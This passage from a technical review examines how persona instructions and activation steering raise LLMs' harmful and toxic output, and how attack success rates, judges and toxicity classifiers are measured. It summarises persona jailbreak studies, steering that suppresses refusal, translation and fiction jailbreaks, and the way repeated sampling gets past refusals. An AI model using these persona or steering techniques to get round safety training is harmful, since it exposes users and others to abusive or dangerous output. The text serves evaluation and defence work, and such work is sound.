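Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, found that the two methods can differ sharply in effect. They wrote 25 personas based on the Big Five personality traits, including conscientiousness and agreeableness. They introduced each persona through either a system prompt of about 50 words or steering, then sent the models about 380 harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as judge.

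| Model | Parameters | ASR with system prompt | ASR with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 28.9% | 3.5% |

Llama's ASR without any persona was 3.3%, so the average persona effect of a system prompt was 14 percentage points.

The personas also ranked differently under steering than in system prompts. On Llama, a conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest in a system prompt, with an ASR of 3.8%, but the most harmful under steering, at 81.8%. Stronger steering alone does not explain this reversal. Li and colleagues obtained these figures after matching how strongly the two methods expressed the persona on harmless prompts. The reversal also appeared when steering was so weak that its overall ASR was below that of system prompts.

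Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Earlier research found a direction in activations that affects whether a model refuses. In Llama, the direction for conscientiousness points partly away from it, so steering towards conscientiousness also pushes the model away from refusing. A system prompt describing a conscientious person doesn't have this side effect. In the layers that matter most for safety, activations from two kinds of persona prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Activations under steering had a similarity of only 0.11 to 0.20 with those from prompts. Li and colleagues caution that the explanation works for single traits on Llama and may not apply to other models or combinations of traits.

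These results limit what steering can show about persona instructions. Bigelow and colleagues studied the same Llama model but measured agreement with a persona's opinions, not compliance with harmful requests. Steering may change opinions much as a prompt does but affect refusal quite differently.

When Li and colleagues added five harmless dialogues in the persona's voice to the prompt, the ASR fell from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama and from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma, but only from 25.2% to 22.5% on Qwen3.5-9B. The mixture account can explain the drops, since polite dialogues are evidence for the well-behaved component, but it doesn't explain why the ASR fell so little on Qwen.

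### Persona and refusal as separate directions

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a persona does not simply reverse the refusal direction, so restoring that direction may not be enough to restore refusal. The direction that a role-play prompt added to activations had a cosine similarity of +0.65 with the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B, but a negative similarity in every model tested that was not a standard transformer. In one experiment, strengthening refusal alone only halved a role-play attack's success rate, because the model returned to the persona as it generated text. Suppressing the persona direction as well reduced the success rate to 17.5%.

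A model might also recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) examines recognition and refusal separately, and also the link between them. Reversing selected internal changes produced by role play made the models refuse again, which is evidence that those changes helped cause the compliance.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) provides weaker evidence from a model fine-tuned to behave in an evil way. Successful persona jailbreaks produced much more activity along an "evil" direction than failed direct requests did. However, the measurement averaged activations over the reply, so the harmful text itself may have caused some of the difference.

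### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* gives the most detailed picture of where personas lie in a model's activations, covering Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, with five system prompts per character. They then averaged the activations for each character and for the model's ordinary replies. The assistant axis is the direction from the average across all characters to the average for ordinary replies. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards near the other.

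The axis seems to exist before safety training. Steering the base version of Gemma 2 27B towards the assistant end made it more likely to complete sentences about itself as a therapist or consultant would. Post-training therefore appears to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters already in the base model, much as the persona selection model proposes.

The researchers then tested 1,100 pairs of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question. The models gave harmful replies in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given only the questions. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis made harmful replies much less common. In most cases the model still answered but gave harmless advice, and refusals rose only slightly, so the axis does not simply control whether a model refuses.

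In a separate test, Qwen first played a character while answering an innocent question and then received a harmful one. Characters further from the assistant tended to give more harmful replies, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon's replies were more harmful. Leaving the assistant persona seems to make harmful behaviour possible, while the particular character affects how likely it is. This fits a mixture of many characters better than a mixture of two components.

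Constant steering can distort ordinary replies, so the researchers developed activation capping, which acts only when the model moves too far from the assistant:

h → h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie along it, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the current value is 2, the formula adds 3v to raise the value to 5. If the value is 7, nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of values from their recorded replies, which was close to the assistant's average. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

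Capping reduced harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that movement along the axis causes part of the persona effect. Both the explanation and the defence are far from complete, since a 60% cut from the original rates would still leave harmful replies to roughly 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks.

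### How far the findings reach small models

The smallest model Li and colleagues compared has 8 billion parameters. The smallest in *The Assistant Axis* has 27 billion, because its researchers chose the largest models they had the resources to run. Neither study shows whether a model with 1 to 4 billion parameters has a comparable axis, or whether capping would work on it.

Arora and colleagues included small models in their tests of the Bayesian formula. They compared its predictions with models' responses to long series of examples, some of them harmful. The typical error was 14% of the average value for Llama 3.2 1B, 17% for Llama 3.2 3B and 29% for Gemma 2B, compared with 7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well, so even a good fit would not show that a small model weighs evidence in this way.

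Bigelow and colleagues also tried steering phi-4-mini-instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and found no clear effect. The model may represent personas in a form that a single direction can't capture, the method may have found a poor direction, or the model may not represent those personas clearly. A developer trying activation capping on a small model should therefore first check that steering along the axis changes the model's answers to harmless questions such as "Who are you?".

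## How the change in harmful output is measured

To find out whether a persona instruction makes a model's output more harmful, a tester chooses a set of requests, runs each one with and without the persona under the same settings, scores the replies and compares the scores. Each of these steps can create an apparent persona effect or hide a real one.

### Choosing the requests

A request belongs in a test of harmful output only if answering it would do harm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten in each of 16 categories. Without any jailbreak, models had complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with as many as 94% in some categories. Some requests in the adult content category only asked for help such as tips on dating apps. Of the ten political requests, Chouldechova and colleagues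 found that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, two clearly would not, and seven were borderline.

Models answer harmless requests with or without a persona, so including them in the test makes the persona's measured effect smaller. If half the requests are harmless ones that the model always answers, and a persona raises the attack success rate (ASR) on the other half by 18 percentage points, the overall ASR rises by only 9 points.

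Toxicity tests often use unfinished text instead of requests. For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half. The model continues the first half. This suits base models, but a chat model may comment on the fragment or ask what the user wants. About 22,000 of the first halves are toxic. Testers should report results for these separately, because continuing an insult is a different failure from producing one after non-toxic text.

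### Settings and controls

Both runs need the same copy of the model, chat template, reply length limit and sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Some chat templates insert a default system message if the tester supplies none. With these templates, adding a persona to the system prompt also removes the default message, so the two runs differ in two ways.

Replies in character may also be longer, which could raise their toxicity scores even if they are no ruder. In tests for *GLM-130B* (2022), researchers noticed that Perspective API scores seemed to rise with sentence length, so they scored only the first complete sentence of each output. This avoids some of the problem but misses any abuse that comes later, so it makes sense to also report the average reply length for both runs.

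A persona instruction gives the model a particular character, but it also makes the prompt longer and tells the model to answer as someone else. Besides the baseline, two controls help separate these effects. One replaces the persona with irrelevant text of the same length, such as a description of a river. The other replaces it with an equally long description of a neutral persona, such as an ordinary person. The figures below are invented.

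| Condition | Harmful replies | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4% | |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | 6% | 2 points |
| Neutral persona | 9% | 3 points |
| Persona being tested | 22% | 13 points |

The persona effect is 18 points, but only 13 of them depend on which character the tester chose. Neutral personas can also have a sizeable effect. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, telling the model to answer as a normal person raised its probability of responding to requests for toxic text from 0.13 to 0.38.

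### Measures of toxicity

Let n be the number of requests, k the number of replies to each one, and t(i, j) the toxicity score of reply j to request i. There are three common measures:

mean toxicity = (1/nk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ t(i, j)

expected maximum toxicity = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ t(i, j)

toxicity probability = (1/n) × (number of requests for which maxⱼ t(i, j) ≥ 0.5)

Mean toxicity is the average toxicity score of all the replies. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of the highest scores for each request. Toxicity probability is the share of requests that produced at least one toxic reply.

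Suppose a model gives four replies to each of two requests. The replies to the first request score 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90, and the replies to the second score 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The mean toxicity is 0.225, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.65 and the toxicity probability is 0.5, although only one reply in eight is toxic.

The mean can hide rare but very toxic outputs. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, found that most outputs of the old base model GPT-2 scored close to zero for toxicity, but 4.2% scored above 0.5. Gehman and colleagues generated 25 outputs for each prompt and found that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic output for 48% of non-toxic prompts. The experiments differ, but much of the gap comes from counting prompts instead of outputs. If each output independently had a 4.2% chance of being toxic, 66% of prompts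 would produce at least one toxic output in 25.

*Aya Model* (2024) notes that expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both rise with k, the number of outputs sampled. When Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 write without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. A tester who samples 25 replies with the persona and 5 without it will therefore probably measure higher toxicity with the persona, even if the persona has no effect.

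The baseline also depends heavily on the prompts and on the model's training. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, January 2026) reports measurements of seven models, without personas, on toxic and non-toxic prompts. The table covers the two models that were tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
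|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.84 | 98.75% | 0.35 | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.56 | 62.79% | 0.22 | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.86 | 99.50% | 0.35 | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.66 | 79.26% | 0.19 | 4.67% |

A small persona effect may mean only that the baseline toxicity probability was already near the maximum. A persona could raise the base Llama model's probability on toxic prompts by at most 1.25 percentage points, while the instruction-tuned version's probability on non-toxic prompts could rise by more than 97 points.

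The paper describes toxicity probability as an average score, but the figures in its table can't be averages. The base Llama model has a toxicity probability of 98.75% and an average highest score of 0.84, and an average of all scores can't exceed the average of the highest ones. The figures fit the standard definition much better. Readers comparing studies should check the measure's formula as well as its name.

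### Probability of responding

The probability of responding is the share of replies that are not refusals:

probability of responding = (number of replies that are not refusals) / (n × k)

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* detected refusals from a short list of patterns, such as an apology at the start or the words "language model" anywhere in the reply. This worked well on 200 replies checked by hand, but a persona can change the wording of a refusal. If a model playing a pirate refuses in pirate slang, a list of standard phrases would probably count the refusal as a response.

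A persona can raise mean toxicity by making the model respond more often, by making its responses more toxic, or both. The two can be separated as follows, where R is the probability of responding:

mean toxicity = R × (mean toxicity of responses) + (1 − R) × (mean toxicity of refusals)

If responses have an average toxicity score of 0.50 and refusals 0.02, raising the response rate R from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the overall mean from about 0.12 to 0.40. The persona has made the model refuse less often, but the responses are no more toxic than before.

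### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

With one reply per request, the attack success rate is

ASR = (number of requests whose reply the judge labels harmful) / n

With several replies, many researchers count a request as a success if any of its replies is harmful. The result is still called ASR, but it answers a different question. If each reply has an independent probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply in K attempts is

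1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, 22% with 25 and 63% with 100. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had 392 replies per request and the other had one. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance per reply produces at least one success 98% of the time. A persona tested with five replies per request needs to be compared with a baseline that also has five.

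### The persona effect as a difference and a ratio

If H₁ is the harm score with the persona and H₀ the score at baseline, then

persona effect = H₁ − H₀

ratio = H₁ / H₀

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 harmful requests, once with the persona and once without. The model gives 4 harmful replies without the persona and 22 with it. Two of the requests produce harmful replies both times.

| | Harmful with persona | Harmless with persona | Total |
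|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful at baseline | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmless at baseline | 20 | 76 | 96 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The persona effect is 18 percentage points, and the ratio is 5.5. To see whether chance could explain the rise, the tester can use McNemar's test, which considers only the discordant pairs, meaning the requests whose result changed. Here 20 changed from harmless to harmful and 2 changed the other way. If the persona had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 in 22 tosses:

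p = 2 × (1 + 22 + 231) / 2²² ≈ 0.0001

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one or two heads. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the persona effect runs from 10 to 26 points, so it is much more certain that the effect exists than how large it is.

This calculation requires each request's result in both runs, because the totals of 4 and 22 do not show how many requests changed in each direction. The 100 requests must also be distinct, since 25 replies to each of 4 requests are weak evidence of how the model would handle other requests.

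The difference and the ratio can rank the same results in opposite orders.

| Harmful at baseline | Harmful with persona | Persona effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 18 points | 5.5 |
| 1 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 5 points | 6.0 |
| 50 of 100 | 68 of 100 | 18 points | 1.36 |

The rise from 1 to 6 has the largest ratio, but it adds only five harmful replies, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 0.06. The weakly trained model in the last row starts at 50, so its ratio cannot exceed 2 even if the persona makes every reply harmful. The ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero. The difference is easier to interpret, but a reader still needs both original rates to see how harmful the model was to begin with.

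Some small models have high baselines. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, the MobileLLaMA, Dolly and TinyLlama families appeared more resistant to complex jailbreaks than to direct requests. Subtracting the baseline would give a negative effect for those jailbreaks. The models may simply have failed to follow a complicated prompt, so a negative effect would not mean that the jailbreaks had made them safer in any useful sense.

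### How the judge can change the result

The simplest automated check searches each reply for refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a successful jailbreak. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that methods focused on non-refusal greatly overstate how effective jailbreaks are compared with human judgement. Jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make a model less capable, so a reply may sound compliant but contain nothing useful.

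In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight kinds of jailbreak on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. One method looked for refusal phrases, another used a fine-tuned classifier, and the third asked the language model Qwen3-30B to follow StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. Those instructions combine three ratings:

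score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while s and c rate how specific and convincing the reply is, from 1 to 5. A reply that doesn't refuse and is rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625, which counts as a success because it exceeds 0.5.

The methods' results differed most for requests translated into languages that are rare in training data. The average ASR for these requests was 96.0% with phrase matching, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with Qwen3. This jailbreak ranked first of the eight with phrase matching and the classifier, but last with Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 replies from one model that a separate scorer had selected for the classifier, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

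Like phrase matching, the classifier gave surprising results. A fictional-story template had an ASR of zero on all three models when the classifier scored the outputs, but 37.3% when Qwen3 scored them. Persona-based jailbreaks also produce fiction, so a classifier that misses harm in stories could miss most of a persona's effect.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked Llama 2 7B the same 50 requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak. In the main test, with one reply per request, this model's baseline ASR had been zero by all three methods. With 100 replies per request, the ASR was 100% by phrase matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. Some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. About 42% of requests had at least one successful reply, according to an informal check by hand. Phrase matching therefore overstated the ASR, but the model did comply with many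 requests it had refused on the first attempt.

Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment or test for statistical significance, and they had no independent human labels to check Qwen3 against. Still, the disagreements are large enough to be good evidence that an attack success rate means little without a description of the judge.

StrongREJECT scores replies partly on how specific and convincing they are. These criteria suit dangerous instructions better than toxic text, since an insult can hurt without being either. To measure toxic text, a tester needs a judge that scores replies on whether they abuse or demean someone.

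### When the judge's errors depend on style

Even a good judge makes two kinds of error. It misses some harmful replies and flags some harmless ones. If a is the true share of harmful replies, T the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and F the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the expected ASR is

measured ASR = T × a + F × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can have different ASRs if the judge makes different errors on each. The same problem can arise when comparing a baseline run with a persona run. If T and F are the same in both runs, the measured persona effect is the true effect multiplied by T − F, so the judge's errors shrink the measured effect but do not create one. But personas change how a model writes, which may also change T and F.

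Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether a reply's style affects how judge models classify it. They used 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had another model rewrite them in different styles. People who relabeled the storytelling versions gave every reply its original label, but the verdicts of several judge models changed. HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the harmful replies in this style, up from 12%, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 70%, up from 50%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful replies but wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12%.

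If a classifier's error rates change with writing style, the measured results can hide a large effect. Suppose the true rates of harmful output are 4% at baseline and 22% with a persona that makes the model write stories. Suppose also that HarmBench's classifier has the error rates measured by Eiras and colleagues, who found that it wrongly flagged 22% of harmless replies in the original style and 14% in the storytelling style.

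Baseline: 0.88 × 0.04 + 0.22 × 0.96 = 0.246

With persona: 0.64 × 0.22 + 0.14 × 0.78 = 0.250

The measured persona effect would be 0.4 points instead of 18. This example is extreme, because most harmless baseline replies would be plain refusals, and the classifier would probably flag fewer than 22% of those.

Judges also differ on the same replies. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 (83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (it flagged 97.4% of the harmful replies). It would therefore report about 117 harmful replies for every 100 actual ones. Three general language models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94 but recalls of only 0.06 to 0.65, and the one with the lowest recall would report fewer than 8 harmful replies for every 100 actual ones.

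Judges did even worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which was based on 6,642 human labels. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, four common safety judges often did little better than guessing. Replies from the smaller models, including one with 1 billion parameters, were slightly harder to judge. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had flagged, so the sample left out the obvious refusals that make up much of an ordinary test. It also can't be used to estimate how much harm that first judge missed.

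The study corrects an attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the judge's precision. If a judge flags 30% of replies and only 60% of those are harmful, the corrected ASR is 18%. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back harmful replies the judge missed. Using several judges may not help much, because in some cases they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

More detailed instructions help some judges. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), methods that split the decision into smaller criteria seemed better at separating real compliance from replies that only looked compliant, though ambiguous replies without a refusal remained hard to classify. But *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most judges became much less accurate when researchers gave them a different definition of harm, so a tester can't assume that a general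 safety judge will measure hate speech just because the prompt defines it.

*Style Over Substance* (2026) recommends rewriting the replies in another style without changing their content, scoring them again and reporting how many verdicts change. For some judges, adding a single sentence changed 8% to 20% of verdicts. For persona tests, people should also label a random sample of replies from both runs without knowing which run each reply came from. The sample should include replies the judge called harmless, so that people can find harm the judge missed.

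### What the scores miss

A toxicity classifier and a search for refusal phrases fail on different replies. The table shows the likely results for four replies a persona might produce.

| Reply | Toxicity classifier | Refusal-phrase search | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, polite argument that a group is inferior | Low score | Success | Harmful |
| Criticism of a slur that quotes the slur | High score | Success | Harmless |
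| A villain's theatrical growling, followed by a safe answer | Possibly high | Success | Harmless |
| Off-topic text, or one harmless phrase repeated to the length limit | Low score | Success | Harmless |

The phrase search counts all four replies as successful because none contains a refusal. The last case matters especially for small models, which can drift off topic or repeat themselves. If a persona makes a model incoherent, a phrase search can show a large persona effect even when no reply is harmful.

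The classifier makes errors largely because it scores text without context. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API has labelled replies opposing hate as hateful and given high scores to slurs that members of a group use among themselves. It also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Its scores agree fairly well with people's judgements on average, but less well for text written by models. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 outputs from GPT-2.

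Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation omits. Some jailbreak prompts ask for an ordinary reply followed by one in character. If the ordinary reply fills the first 501 characters, the toxic part does not affect the score. A tester can avoid this by splitting long replies into shorter pieces and scoring each one, provided they do the same for the baseline.

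### The end of Perspective API

As of 5 December 2026, Perspective API is still running but will close at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and is not offering direct help with moving to another service.

The closure will make old results impossible to check, but they were already hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without publishing a list of changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored old data. According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark changed. A tester who scored the baseline before such an update and the persona run after it could have mistaken the update's effect for the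 persona's.

No single tool replaces Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it reflects much of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent, so it is a poor choice for distinguishing a forced-phrase persona that swears cheerfully from a hostile one. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can update the underlying model without renaming it, which could cause the same problem as Perspective's silent updates.

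Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights, so a tester can keep an exact copy. Both take a definition of harm in the prompt. This makes them more flexible, but their results may change with the definition. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose version is recorded and whose scores have been checked against real data.

Perspective scores have also been released for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts to see how its scores differ from Perspective's. Anyone who changes classifier still has to rescore both the baseline and persona replies, because scores from different classifiers aren't directly comparable.

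## What personas do to toxic and discriminatory output

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* was the first large study to measure how personas affect toxicity, using 504,450 replies from gpt-3.5-turbo. Later researchers repeated the comparison on other models, and a separate group tested whether role play makes models endorse stereotypes. Only the stereotype tests include small language models.

### ChatGPT in March 2023

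*Toxicity in ChatGPT* gave ChatGPT 90 personas, mostly politicians, dictators, journalists and other public figures, along with 12 ordinary names and nine generic descriptions such as "a good person". ChatGPT commented on groups, countries and other entities, and separately continued 2,000 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective API scored the output for toxicity.

| Persona | Toxicity, comments | Probability of responding | Toxicity, continuations |
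|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.53 |

The persona effect of "a bad person" on comments was 0.51, but the design inflates the scores because the requests already asked for something negative about the entity and the researchers took the highest score from five replies. The continuation task used one reply per prompt and never asked for abuse, although about half of its prompts were toxic. The effect there was still large, at 0.33.

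ChatGPT must have written much harsher answers as "a bad person", because more frequent answers alone don't explain the jump in toxicity. For "a normal person", at least one of five independent replies would be an answer about 91% of the time, yet toxicity reached only 0.14.

Named figures had smaller effects, which depended heavily on the request. Dictator personas averaged 0.40 on comments but only 0.16 on continuations, which was 0.07 above the baseline. Businesspeople averaged 0.15 on comments and 0.11 on continuations. Naming a famous person seems to have raised toxicity little unless the user also asked for hostility, whereas a description such as "nasty" raised it in both tasks.

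Across all personas, the average toxicity score was 0.17 when users asked for any kind of comment, 0.28 when they asked for something bad and 0.32 when they asked for something toxic. Even with the neutral request, more than 8% of replies scored above 0.5.

The researchers also asked an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, how likely each persona was to be good or bad. The probability it gave for "bad" had a correlation of 0.7 with the toxicity of the persona's replies. This fits the idea that a name alone can bring hostile associations, but it is only a correlation, and the replies came from a different model.

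### Four Chinese models

The 2026 version of *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* applies much the same design to Qwen-Turbo, Ernie-4.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. All four run on their providers' servers, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. The researchers translated the ChatGPT personas into Chinese and dropped those they considered culturally unsuitable. They asked the models for comments on 240 groups in Chinese society, using six request templates that ranged from "good" to "toxic". With three replies per combination, this produced more than 1.4 million texts.

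The study's most striking result is that Ernie's toxicity rose more than 40-fold when it played "a dreadful person" and was asked to say something good about a group. Ernie's median toxicity on such requests was below 0.03, so even a moderate score gives a very large ratio.

The researchers also ran regressions to estimate how much toxicity rose above each model's default, in points on the 0-to-1 scale. "Basic personas" in the table are the nine bare descriptions, seven of them unpleasant.

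| Model | Example of a ratio to the default | Example of a rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie-4.5-Turbo | Over 40 ("dreadful") | About 0.21 (basic personas) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Over 10 ("nasty") | Nearly 0.40 (ancient and early medieval dictators) |
| Qwen-Turbo | 9.4 ("hateful") | About 0.145 (basic personas) |
| Hunyuan-Standard | 1 to 1.3 ("horrible") | About 0.075 (basic personas) |

Ernie looks by far the most affected when the increase is measured as a ratio, but DeepSeek had the larger rise in points. A reader who saw only the 40-fold figure would probably worry about the wrong model, although the examples cover different personas and so do not rank the models exactly.

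Some personas increased both refusals and toxicity. Most personas made Qwen and Ernie less likely to refuse, as one might expect, but all the basic personas, pleasant and unpleasant, made DeepSeek more likely to refuse. The unpleasant ones also made DeepSeek's remaining replies much more toxic, and the study scores toxicity only in replies that aren't refusals. The unpleasant personas would seem to make DeepSeek safer if only refusals were measured.

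Wherever the persona's gender made a statistically significant difference, models refused more often when playing a woman than when playing a man. The researchers suggest this is because the training data associates women with caution and empathy, but they didn't test that explanation.

In another experiment, the researchers sent a subset of the requests ten times. Hunyuan's refusal rate fell from near 50% to above 30%, and Ernie's from about 20% to 8%. The models had no memory of earlier attempts, and the study counts a request as refused only if the model refuses every time, so more attempts can only lower the rate. The fall therefore does not necessarily mean that repetition weakens a safeguard, as the researchers concluded. Repetition still matters in practice, because someone with a model on a laptop can ask as often as they like.

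The researchers also tried to reduce toxicity without retraining. They reran the 1,000 combinations of persona, template and group that had produced Qwen's most toxic replies, and had a second model review each new reply and suggest changes, for up to three rounds. Most of the original toxicity scores were between 0.6 and 0.8, and after the reviews the medians were between 0.1 and 0.3. Ernie was a better reviewer than a second copy of Qwen.

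Part of this improvement would probably have happened without the reviewer. The 1,000 replies were the worst of several hundred thousand, and Qwen was sampling at a temperature of 1, so asking again would often have given a milder reply. A comparison with fresh, unreviewed replies to the same 1,000 requests would show how much the reviewer contributed.

### Personality traits

The HEXACO study provides the clearest evidence that a persona can lower toxicity as well as raise it. Wang and colleagues wrote one high and one low persona for each of the six HEXACO personality traits, such as agreeableness and honesty-humility. They tested the twelve personas on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Before measuring toxicity, they gave each model a standard 100-question personality test to check that the instructions worked, and the models' answers moved in the intended direction.

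The models then continued 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives their average Perspective scores.

| Model | No persona | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.132 | 0.064 | 0.330 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.212 | 0.091 | 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.261 | 0.106 | 0.367 |

Low agreeableness raised toxicity on all three models, by an average of 0.137, and high agreeableness lowered it by an average of 0.115. These figures are not directly comparable with the ChatGPT figures, which use the highest of several replies rather than the average over all replies. On BOLD, a set of neutral openings about professions, religions and other topics, low agreeableness also raised toxicity, from 0.031 to 0.153 on Llama.

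Some of the benefit of high agreeableness may come from having any persona at all. On Llama, eleven of the twelve personas lowered toxicity, including low conscientiousness and low extraversion. The ten personas not based on agreeableness had an average toxicity of 0.140. Compared with that average, high agreeableness lowered toxicity by only about 0.05, while low agreeableness raised it by about 0.18. The study had no neutral persona as a control, but the effect of having any persona does not easily explain the increase from low agreeableness.

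Wang and colleagues also measured discrimination, using 29,246 questions from a benchmark called BBQ. Each question describes two people from different groups and asks, for example, which of them did something wrong, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is always "unknown". The bias score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that pick a group − 1)

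If a model wrongly picks a group on 10% of questions and follows the stereotype in 80% of those cases, its score is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. A score of zero can mean that the model always answers "unknown" or that its errors follow the stereotype as often as they go against it.

With low agreeableness, the score rose from 1.5% to 6.4% on Llama, from 1.6% to 3.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from about zero to 1.9% on Qwen. High agreeableness lowered the score on GPT-4o-mini but made almost no difference on Llama. An agreeable persona therefore seems to soften language more reliably than it removes prejudice.

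The low honesty-humility persona shows this gap between tone and prejudice. It made the models flatter people extravagantly, and Llama's toxicity fell from 0.212 to 0.115, so a toxicity classifier would have rated the persona as an improvement. But Llama's bias score rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 1.6% to 2.5%.

None of these toxicity studies tested a model known to have 5 billion parameters or fewer. Two of the HEXACO models have 70 billion or more, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini. Results from large models can't show how a small model would respond. It might follow a hostile persona more readily because of weaker safety training, or be less affected because it plays the part badly.

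### Stereotypes and role play

There is some evidence on discrimination in small models. In *Are Large Language Models Really Bias-Free?*, Cantini, Cosenza and colleagues (2024) tested nine models, from StableLM2 with 1.6 billion parameters to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each request asked the model to choose which of two groups completed a sentence expressing a stereotype. The sentences covered seven categories, such as age, religion and disability, with two sentences per category and ten replies per sentence.

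A model could refuse, give an unbiased answer that chose neither group, follow the stereotype or reverse it. If R, D, S and C are the shares of these four kinds of reply, then
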